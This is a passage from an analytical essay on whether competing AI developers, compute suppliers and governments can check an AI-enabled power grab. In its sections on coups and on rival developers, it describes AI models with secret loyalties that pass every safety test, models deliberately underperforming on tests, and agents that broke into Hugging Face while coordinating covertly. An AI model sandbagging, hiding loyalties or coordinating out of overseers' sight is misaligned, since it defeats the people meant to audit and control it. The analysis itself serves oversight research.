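That is enough to estimate the size of a tenant's next model, which developers guard closely. Suppose a tenant runs 100,000 chips at full capacity for 90 days. With the same rough figures for chip speed and useful work as in the estimate for Mistral's cluster, the total is about 8 × 10^26 operations, nearly eight times California's threshold. The landlord then has a fair idea of the model's size, perhaps months before its release, and learns even more from an order for a much bigger cluster placed a year ahead.

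This kind of knowledge matters for competition but hardly at all for the other two risks. It also goes mostly to the supplier. Anthropic learns little about Gemini from renting Google's chips.

### Taking the capacity away

For checks on power, the worry is that someone who controls a supplier could disable a developer at a critical moment, such as when the developer is exposing a power grab or the authorities are using its models to investigate one. SpaceX is the clearest example because Musk controls it and its contracts are so easy to end. He once called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", as IBTimes UK recalled. Within months SpaceX was supplying Anthropic with computing power, but his opinion could change again.

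The long contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft protect Anthropic less here than their length suggests. The exit terms that Sean described mostly limit when Anthropic may leave, and the shortfall payments make leaving expensive. If a supplier broke its contract, Anthropic could sue for damages, but it would still need computers to run its models during the case. Anthropic would have at least 90 days to prepare in an ordinary commercial dispute, but someone trying to seize lasting power might cut off its access without notice.

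### Ninety days against a year or more

A lost supplier does harm for as long as the customer goes without a replacement, so the damage depends on two lengths of time, the notice period and the time it takes to find new capacity. A rough measure is

lost compute = supplier's share × (time to replace − notice period)

Suppose a supplier provides 40% of a developer's compute, gives three months' notice, and takes 15 months to replace. The developer loses 40% of its compute for 12 months, which is equivalent to shutting down completely for 4.8 months. Halving its reliance on that supplier would cut the loss to 2.4 months. Keeping the 40% share but negotiating a 12-month notice period would cut it to 1.2 months. A list of suppliers and their shares can therefore leave out the contract term that matters most, the notice period.

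Replacing a supplier's compute can take anywhere from weeks to years. Microsoft's contract with Anthropic dates from November 2025, and its minimum spending period began a year later. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that TeraWulf filed a lease in July 2026 for about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, with delivery spread over 2027 and 2028. SpaceX started handing over capacity within weeks of the May announcement because the chips were already in place. Few landlords can deliver that quickly, since large idle data centres are rare when demand for compute is high.

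About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments include termination rights or depend on conditions such as a supplier raising finance or securing a site. Only $4.3 billion of that was due by the end of September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and Anthropic could lose access to SpaceX's computers months earlier. Some replacement capacity may also never arrive. For example, a $34.9 billion commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

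SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute is large but hard to estimate. At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would cost Anthropic $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, about half of it for short-term compute that probably came mostly from SpaceX. If the other half stayed the same, SpaceX would receive roughly two thirds of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending. Its share of the computing would be lower, since Anthropic pays more per chip for short-term capacity, and should fall as capacity from the long-term contracts starts to arrive.

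Politics could make everyone wait longer for new data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned on a pause in approving them, and Deutsche Bank's analysts warned that SpaceX's own construction there might be delayed, 凤凰网 reported. Slower construction would make existing data centres more valuable and so give their owners more leverage.

### One file that stopped two chatbots

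A supplier can cut off service by accident as well as on purpose. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage that lasted about three hours. An engineer's change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection software loads. The file exceeded a built-in limit, which crashed the software on machines around the world. People trying to reach ChatGPT and Claude got error pages, and so did users of X, where many people use Grok. Gemini, which Google delivers over its own network, was largely unaffected.

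The models themselves were fine, but OpenAI and Anthropic had put the same company in front of their websites. A survey of who rents chips from whom would not have shown this shared dependence.

The Cloudflare failure lasted only three hours, which is minor compared with losing a data centre, but it took down ChatGPT and Claude together. If each were down 1% of the time, independently, both would be down for 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. The Cloudflare failure alone caused more than three years' worth of that shared downtime. A hospital or security team that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT would have had neither, while one that had chosen Gemini as its backup would probably have had a working system.

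Dependencies of this kind can pass through several companies. In June 2025 a failure at Google Cloud took down part of Cloudflare, because Cloudflare kept some of its data there. Websites that relied on Cloudflare could have gone down even if they did not use Google themselves.

### How well do the defences work?

Anthropic protects itself mainly by using several types of chip from different suppliers. It runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD, with software that moves work between them. Forlini reported that Anthropic spent years building that software. InterCapital, an investment firm, put Amazon's planned Trainium capacity at up to 5 gigawatts and the TPUs from Google and Broadcom at about 3.5 gigawatts. A flaw in one type of chip, or a dispute with one supplier, should leave most of Anthropic's compute working.

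Using several suppliers makes total failure much less likely but partial failures more common. If four suppliers each have an independent 5% chance of serious disruption in a year, the chance that at least one is disrupted is about 19%, and the chance that all four are is about 1 in 160,000. The second figure holds only if the disruptions are independent, but the suppliers share suppliers of their own. Rijo estimates that up to $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals run on Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity from other companies, and it told investors in October that some of this was arriving late.

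A developer that built its own data centres would not have to rent from rivals. Anthropic has begun a version of this called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings while Anthropic leases the machines. Its biggest partner there is Broadcom, which sells no competing model and so has no reason to favour one. This arrangement protects well against self-interested pricing and spying by rivals. It does less to secure supply, because some of the new partners rely on borrowed money that Anthropic cannot guarantee. Owning data centres also doesn't always remove the need to rent. Google designs its own chips and has some of the world's largest data centres, but it still had to rent from SpaceX.

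Another defence is the supplier's need for the revenue. The yearly value of Anthropic's contract equalled 63% of revenue for SpaceX, 4.1% for Google's parent company, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX may also have had little use for some of the computers it rented out. It had struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other sites for training Grok, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

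How well the rent protects Anthropic from eviction depends on how quickly SpaceX could find another tenant at the same price, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose losing SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic $2 billion of sales a month, a tenth of those sales would go to Grok, and half of that tenth would be profit. SpaceX would then gain $100 million a month by evicting Anthropic. If the chips sat idle for a month, SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion in rent, equal to 31 months of that gain. If another tenant moved in immediately at the same price, SpaceX would lose no rent and keep the $100 million a month.

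In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was so scarce. SpaceX therefore needs Anthropic's rent least when compute is scarce, which is also when Anthropic would find it hardest to replace the chips. In a glut, SpaceX would need Anthropic badly, and Anthropic could look for other suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first, because SpaceX's capacity is expensive and easy to cancel. That seems right if the long-term capacity arrives on time.

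### The layers nobody can leave

No American developer can spread its risk across several chip manufacturers at anything like the scale it needs. Developers can choose between Trainium, TPUs and GPUs, but TSMC makes all three, using ASML's machines. Memory comes from three suppliers, two of them South Korean. Building a replacement factory takes years even for TSMC, which announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024.

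If TSMC stopped production tomorrow, however, because of an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan, the chips already in data centres would keep running for years. Developers would lose the compute they were about to add. A developer that had planned to double its compute over the coming year would end the year with half of what it expected, and so would any American rival with the same plan. The developer with the most chips when production stopped would be very hard to catch.

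Nvidia's power is more immediate, because it can decide every quarter who gets scarce chips first. Google makes a similar choice each time it divides TPUs between Gemini and Claude. Chinese developers that rely on Huawei and SMIC would lose much less from a halt at TSMC, so DeepSeek or Z.ai may be a better backup for OpenAI than Anthropic is if TSMC stops production.

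## Checks on a power grab: what other developers must be able to do

A developer whose models keep running when a rival's fail gives customers a useful backup. To act as a check on a power grab, it must also be able to notice the attempt and help people resist it. The abilities it needs for this depend on how someone would use AI to seize power.

The fullest account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the fact that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Their reluctance to carry out illegal orders has been a major check on power. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. The argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, well beyond the models of April 2025.

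### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The simplest route to a power grab is AI that openly obeys one leader. Suppose an army rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis, and the maker trains them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Some robots might then obey an illegal order, such as one to surround the legislature. This could happen even if nobody who wrote the rules was planning a coup. A president can ask for obedience as commander-in-chief, and it is hard to specify what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when courts and officials disagree about what the law is.

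A secret loyalty is harder to see. In the version that worries Forethought most, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, then tells it to build the next generation of models to serve him or her while passing every safety test. Those models do the same to their successors. Eventually an army buys systems the models designed, and its inspectors find nothing wrong. In 2025 researchers could already train models to deceive their users, but the deception was crude, and hiding the work from colleagues would have been very hard. Automating AI research would make the work easier to hide, because fewer people would see what went into the models.

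A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release a model that is very good at designing weapons. Today their researchers need access to the best models to do their jobs, but if AI did the research, executives could restrict access to themselves.

These routes reinforce each other. An executive with sole use of the best AI researchers could hide a model's secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate its abilities.

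All of this rests on argument and analogy, because nobody has tried to take over a country with AI. The main analogy is with ordinary coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

The nearest thing to evidence on whether rival AI developers could check a power grab comes from countries with several armed forces. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), which Forethought cites, found that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had set up presidential guards or militias to counterbalance the regular army. But these forces also caused resentment that could provoke new coup attempts, and they could turn a quick coup into a civil war. The comparison is loose because AI developers, unlike these forces, are not armed.

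### What another developer adds

To be much use against a power grab, another developer needs models nearly as capable as the ones it is up against. How many months behind it can be and still act as a check depends on the speed of progress. If AI made research ten times faster at both companies, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, so a rival could stop being a check even if the lag stayed at three months.

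A rival developer also needs people who can find wrongdoing and are free to expose it. Its staff know how they would make a model secretly loyal to someone, so they know what to look for. But finding a hidden loyalty takes access as well as skill. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

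A rival usually has only a customer's access, as the fourth team did. It may contribute more by lending experts and methods to an independent auditor with full access.

Outsiders sometimes notice a problem with a developer's models before the developer does. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the agents had been communicating on an improvised message board inside the company since May. A well-hidden loyalty in a model may be harder for outsiders to notice, because there would be no victim to complain until somebody used it.

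Finally, people resisting a power grab must be able to use the rival's models. Courts may need them to examine evidence, and an army may need them to check its other systems. Forethought recommends that armies use AI systems from several developers, so that the systems could monitor each other. Buying from several weapons makers is not enough, because they might all design their products with one developer's AI, and a loyalty hidden in that AI could reach every weapon. The rival must also have enough compute to serve its new users and be willing to let its models do defensive work, which Anthropic's models refused to do for Hugging Face.

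None of this helps if the person seizing power can stop the rival developer, buy its silence or take it over. A developer is a check on somebody only if it is independent of that person, so the same five companies could be good checks on one person and nearly useless against another.

### When the danger is the head of a developer

Other developers are most useful as a check on a power grab by a chief executive, because the chief executive cannot give orders to a competitor's staff and the competitor has a commercial reason to expose any wrongdoing. But if the competitor's engineers build models with the chief executive's AI agents, a secret loyalty in those agents might spread to the competitor's models.

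Someone inside the company may be able to stop the chief executive first. At Anthropic, shareholders' votes decide little about who runs the company. An independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors through a special share, Class T. The seven co-founders hold another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, enough to elect the remaining three directors.

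According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share of the vote follows the split among public shareholders. That share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would then have the most say in the company. The board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which makes a quick takeover of the board harder.

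The trust loses its four-to-three board majority if one of its seats is empty. One was empty in late October 2026, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reported, so the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors. Under the rules in force earlier that month, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If that rule survived the IPO, an empty trust seat would let Amodei, whom the trust is supposed to check, decide tied votes.

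Anthropic's employees can also override the trust on one of its four seats. 凤凰网 reported that when the trust fills that seat, or removes the director in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a staff vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. If the trust tried to remove a director in that seat who had begun siding with the founders, and the staff voted to keep that director, the founders' side would have four votes and the trust's three. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

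The trustees choose their own successors, but the founders helped pick the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." In June, before the IPO, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how that power works or whether it still exists.

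OpenAI's arrangement looks simpler. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It does this through a special share called Class N, which would keep it in control even if it sold its whole financial stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Anthropic also uses the name Class N, but for its non-voting shares. Not For Private Gain reported, however, that the Foundation is not the only party that can remove OpenAI's directors. The group also wants OpenAI, which is planning an IPO, to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive it.

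OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe to release. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for delays twice and met no pushback.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee could catch everything. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. It's unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes that led up to the Hugging Face attack.

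Altman serves alongside the people who are supposed to check him. He sits on the Foundation's board, and nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, are only non-voting observers on the company's board. If Altman were the danger, directors who serve with him on the company's board would have to stop him through the Foundation's board.

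At the other three American developers, control rests on ordinary shareholder votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and neither is its chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has a large majority at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

| Developer | Who chooses the board | Who can overrule the chief executive | Main weakness of that check |
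|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust picks four directors, the founders three | The trust, through its four directors | An empty seat or a staff vote can cost the trust its majority |
| OpenAI | The Foundation picks all directors | The Foundation, and its safety committee on releases | Nearly the same people sit on both boards |
| Google | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Page and Brin | Neither has a majority alone |
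| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody inside the company | Zuckerberg is the chief executive |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk | Nobody inside the company | Musk is the chief executive |

Meta's and SpaceX's directors still owe legal duties that courts can enforce. But a director who opposes the chief executive can lose their seat at the next election, so outside checks, including other developers, matter most at these two companies.

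Formal authority doesn't guarantee that a decision will stand. OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Altman in 2023, but he returned and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety, so a board with evidence of a crime might have held out longer.

OpenAI employees' threat to leave helped bring Altman back because the company needed them. If AI did a company's research, its chief executive could ignore such a threat, even one meant to stop a power grab.

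### When the danger is a head of state

Several companies in one country are a weaker check on that country's leader, who may have legal ways to command them all. They still help a little, because a president who wanted obedient AI would have to win over more executives and keep more engineers quiet. Each company also has its own contracts, and Forethought puts some hope in terms of service that forbid partisan or illegal use, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. But the government can switch to a more compliant supplier, and it may well find one if several companies are available.

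The strongest check would be a developer that the leader has no power over, but foreign developers have drawbacks. American generals would hardly trust a Chinese model to check whether their drones were loyal, and a Chinese developer might welcome turmoil in the United States. Mistral would be easier to trust, but its models lag behind the best American ones.

Open models help check a power grab because people keep their own copies. If a court or a newspaper had already downloaded Mistral Large 4, a president could not switch off that copy by giving Mistral an order. The court or newspaper might still lose the machines needed to run it.

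### When the danger is an owner or supplier

Google and Amazon cannot use their non-voting shares to order Anthropic's staff to keep quiet. They have more power as suppliers of its compute.

Musk has the widest reach of this kind, since he heads one American developer and rents compute to two of the others. Nothing suggests that he plans a power grab, but his position is a useful test. If he attempted one, four other American developers could in principle resist. Google would lose a small part of its compute if he withheld SpaceX's capacity, which would hardly slow it down, while Anthropic might lose more than half. He could not hamper OpenAI or Meta this way, because they don't depend on SpaceX for compute. A chief executive with no compute to withhold could not hamper any of the four this way.

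A cloud company could cut off a rival developer more easily than it could change the loyalties of the rival's models. If it runs those models, it has their weights on its machines, so in theory it could alter them to add a secret loyalty. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training, storing it in several places and checking it regularly. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint. The checks would have to run on machines that the cloud company does not control, or it could fake the result. They also would not reveal a loyalty that was already there when training ended.

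### How much extra developers help

A small calculation shows when adding developers helps. The numbers are invented, because nobody knows how likely a developer is to resist. Suppose there are n other developers, and each resists a power grab with chance q, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them resists is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one does is

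1 − (1 − q)^n

With five other developers and a 30% chance each, this is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%.

Now suppose the person seizing power has a single way to disable every developer, such as an emergency order or control of their compute, and it works with probability c. The developers have a chance to resist only if it fails, so the result is multiplied by (1 − c). If c is 50%, 83% falls to 42%, and even a thousand developers could not raise the figure above 50%.

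Resistance from one developer may not be enough to stop a power grab. The public might dismiss a single accuser as a jealous competitor, or it might take one company to expose the plot and another to supply the models needed to defend against it. The chance that at least two of five developers resist is 47%, or 24% with the lever. The 47% is the chance that at least one resists (83%) minus the chance that exactly one does (5 × 0.3 × 0.7^4, or 36%).

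| Other developers | At least one resists | At least one resists, with the lever | At least two resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 33% | 22% |
| 5 | 83% | 42% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 49% | 85% |

Once a lever exists, weakening it helps more than adding developers. Going from five developers to ten raises the chance that at least one resists from 42% to 49%. Keeping five but halving the lever's chance of working, from 50% to 25%, raises the chance that at least one resists to 62%.

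Putting one developer beyond the lever's reach also raises the chance of resistance more than adding companies within it. If the lever reaches only four of the five, the chance that at least one developer resists is 30% when the lever works and 83% when it fails. Each happens half the time, so the average is 57%, which is higher than with a thousand developers all within reach. This assumes that the outsider is as likely to resist as the others. If a foreign developer had only a 10% chance of resisting, the average would be 44%, barely higher than with all five within reach.

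The formula also assumes that each company decides independently whether to resist, but real decisions would affect each other. If each company waited for another to speak first, shared fear would keep them all silent without anyone ordering it. One company's accusation could also encourage the rest to join in, which would help most where at least two have to resist.

### One Western project

Plans to merge all Western AGI work into a single project are often modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A merger would end the race between Western companies, could combine their compute, and might guard their models better.

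In a Forethought research note on such plans, Davidson and Hadshar questioned how much of this would last. China might respond by merging its own developers, and it would have a stronger motive to steal the project's models. A bigger project also has more people and buildings to protect. They leaned against a merger partly because they thought regulation could curb the worst effects of racing between Western companies. They also argued that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

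With a single project, there would be no other developer to provide comparable models, outside experts or systems that people could use in their own defence. Anyone who wanted to seize power would also have only one organisation to capture.

Defenders of a single project can reply that good design would make up for the lost rivals. Davidson and Hadshar themselves describe one such design, in which many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, while the law stops the project itself from lobbying, buying media companies or making money in certain ways. The companies would help with prices and access, but they would add little protection against a secret loyalty, because a loyalty hidden in the original model could be in every version they sold.

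Inspectors, judges and legislators could be better replacements for other developers. In the calculation above, if five official overseers each have a 30% chance of resisting, the chance that at least one resists is 83%, the same as for five developers. But their value as a check depends on how easily someone could disable them all. Forethought expects that to be easier inside one project, because its checks would be a matter of policy, which its leaders or the government could reverse. Companies compete because they have to, and no single policy decision ends that. Forethought also asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

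That objection is strongest when the danger is the head of the project, who could withhold information from inspectors but could not dismiss the head of a rival company. It is weaker when the danger is a president with leverage over every company. Overseers whom the president cannot remove, such as judges or an allied government, might then be a stronger check than several companies that he can command. One such overseer among five would raise the chance of resistance from 42% to 57%, the same increase as from the developer outside the president's control.

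An international project would build in such overseers by giving several governments a say. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as one way for countries to share decisions. Under it, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without each other's consent. It is not an encouraging precedent, because the United States passed a law in 1946 that largely cut Britain off from atomic research, and Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. Britain had scientists who had worked on the bomb, but Britain had little to bargain with because the factories and the weapons were in America.

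A partner without frontier models of its own might have a legal right to inspect the project's models, but it would probably need the project's own AI for the inspection, and a secretly loyal AI could report that all was well. Two partners could instead train separate lines of models, with different staff in different countries. That would be a good check, but it would amount to having two developers again.

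Companies could reduce the number of independent developers without any government plan. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to say whether that promise still stands. Keeping the promise could reduce racing in the final stage of development, but it would also remove a rival just as another developer was pulling ahead.

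## Legal jurisdiction: what one government can require of all its developers

The five leading American developers answer to one government. That helps if the danger is collusion between companies, or a chief executive who wants to seize power, because the same officials can investigate all five. But if the danger is the president, the government's authority over all five could make them act almost as one company.

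Competition law depends least on developers sharing a home country. Britain's CMA could examine Microsoft's hold over OpenAI because both do business there, and any country where two developers sell can try to keep them competing. A home government has more power, since it can compel executives to testify and order a company to sell a stake. It can also weaken competition by shutting one company out of a market, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026.

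### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and most were undisputed.

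On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He told its executives that he had "many other vendors to choose from". If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which was inconsistent with labelling it a risk.

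Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and several cut off access the same day. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, so the ban, read literally, would have stopped them from renting computers to Anthropic. They continued to do so, and Anthropic's current commitments to Google and Amazon began that spring. But a government that could enforce such a ban would have as much power over a developer as all the companies that rent it computers combined.

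### Who took the work

A developer's refusal to allow a use of its models restrains the government only if no other developer takes the work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Dario Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater". On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms*, the message was that the Pentagon would replace any company that set limits.

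The Pentagon replaced Anthropic. In September it added ChatGPT and Grok to a platform for 3 million military and civilian workers that already offered Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). By early October it had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

More developers make this kind of refusal less effective. Suppose each developer has a 70% chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others. A government with one supplier would face refusal 70% of the time. With five suppliers, it would need only one to agree, and all five would refuse only 17% of the time (0.7^5). More developers do make it more likely that a plot is exposed, because one developer speaking up may be enough.

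Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, and so did four technology trade associations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This support defended a company's right to refuse but did not make the refusal more effective.

Anthropic could afford to say no because its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It had warned the court that frightened customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it was still in good financial health when it went public in November.

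The argument for the Pentagon's position is that a private company should not overrule an elected government on lawful military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the military must be able to rely on a supplier of critical AI, and cannot be sure of doing so if the company reserves control over lawful uses. AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, Amodei would have had something like a veto.

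Rival developers therefore strengthen the state as a check on a company's chief executive, because the state can switch to another supplier. But switching was slow. The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target for removing Claude because the model was built into so many systems. If a chief executive tried to seize power using models that the army already relied on, the army might not have seven months to replace them.

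### Two courts and two statutes

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing, and that Hegseth had misused the supply-chain law. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier. Before the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, one of Hegseth's under secretaries had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

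The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in a case about a separate designation under a different law, passed in 2018. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody can fully predict an AI model. Lin reasoned that this is true of every developer's models, so it gave no reason to single out Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the appeals hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that unpredictability and distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the label. If that view prevails, the Pentagon could use the label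 against any developer it falls out with, since all AI models are unpredictable. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The two rulings are compatible. Under them, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, but the wider ban on Anthropic's dealings with military contractors is unlawful. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely, because the court has reversed three rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

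Federal and state laws limit a president's power over developers, even when they are all in one jurisdiction. Congress had set conditions on the supply-chain label, including a written finding that no milder measure would work, and the government admitted to procedural errors. California and New York have their own laws on frontier developers, which a president cannot repeal.

But these checks are slow. Agencies dropped Claude within hours of Trump's post, but Lin's ruling came six months later. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. A leader seizing power could probably point to an emergency too.

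### The NSA's request

The Pentagon needed only one willing company because it wanted something done. In the autumn, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wanted to stop something, which takes the agreement of every company that could do it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the administration asked them to pause the work, but it was unclear whether all of them did. Anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive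 work and give it a first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

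The companies did not mention a pause or a request from the NSA, or say which cryptography was affected. But they argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a mild protest. A day later, Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such work.

If Reuters' sources are right, three competitors stopped the same research within about two months, without any published order. That is good evidence that the US government can get all three to act, but weaker evidence that they would obey a request they thought was wrong. They had reported the weaknesses themselves, and a careful company might have paused such work anyway. Anthropic's refusal in February is better evidence of what happens when a developer disagrees, though only one developer disagreed then.

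The secrecy makes it harder to judge how independent the developers are. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". An outside observer would have seen three companies making their own decisions about cryptography.

### One rule and one gap

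Rules that apply to every developer can make each one safer and still leave them more likely to fail together. If two developers each have an independent 10% chance of a serious failure in a year, there is a 19% chance that at least one fails and a 1% chance that both do.

Now a government imposes a good safety rule on both. It prevents most failures, but it has a gap with a 2% chance of catching both developers at once. If each also keeps a 2% chance of failing for reasons of its own, these are the results:

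| | No common rule | Common rule with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A given developer fails | 10% | 4% |
| At least one fails | 19% | 6% |
| Both fail | 1% | 2% |

The rule is a large improvement if a single failure would be a disaster, but it makes things slightly worse if the main danger is having no working backup. A better rule, with a 0.5% gap, would improve all three figures, so this is more a reason to write common rules carefully than a reason to avoid them.

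Both 2026 cases show how such a gap could arise. A pause on cryptography research makes it less likely that someone gets a new attack from an American model. But if encryption that banks still use has a weakness, none of the paused developers is looking for it, and a less scrupulous group may find it first.

Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract could have a similar effect. Amodei had told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, the order would put the same loopholes in every supplier's terms, whereas restrictions written by each company would probably have had different ones.

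### What a developer abroad adds

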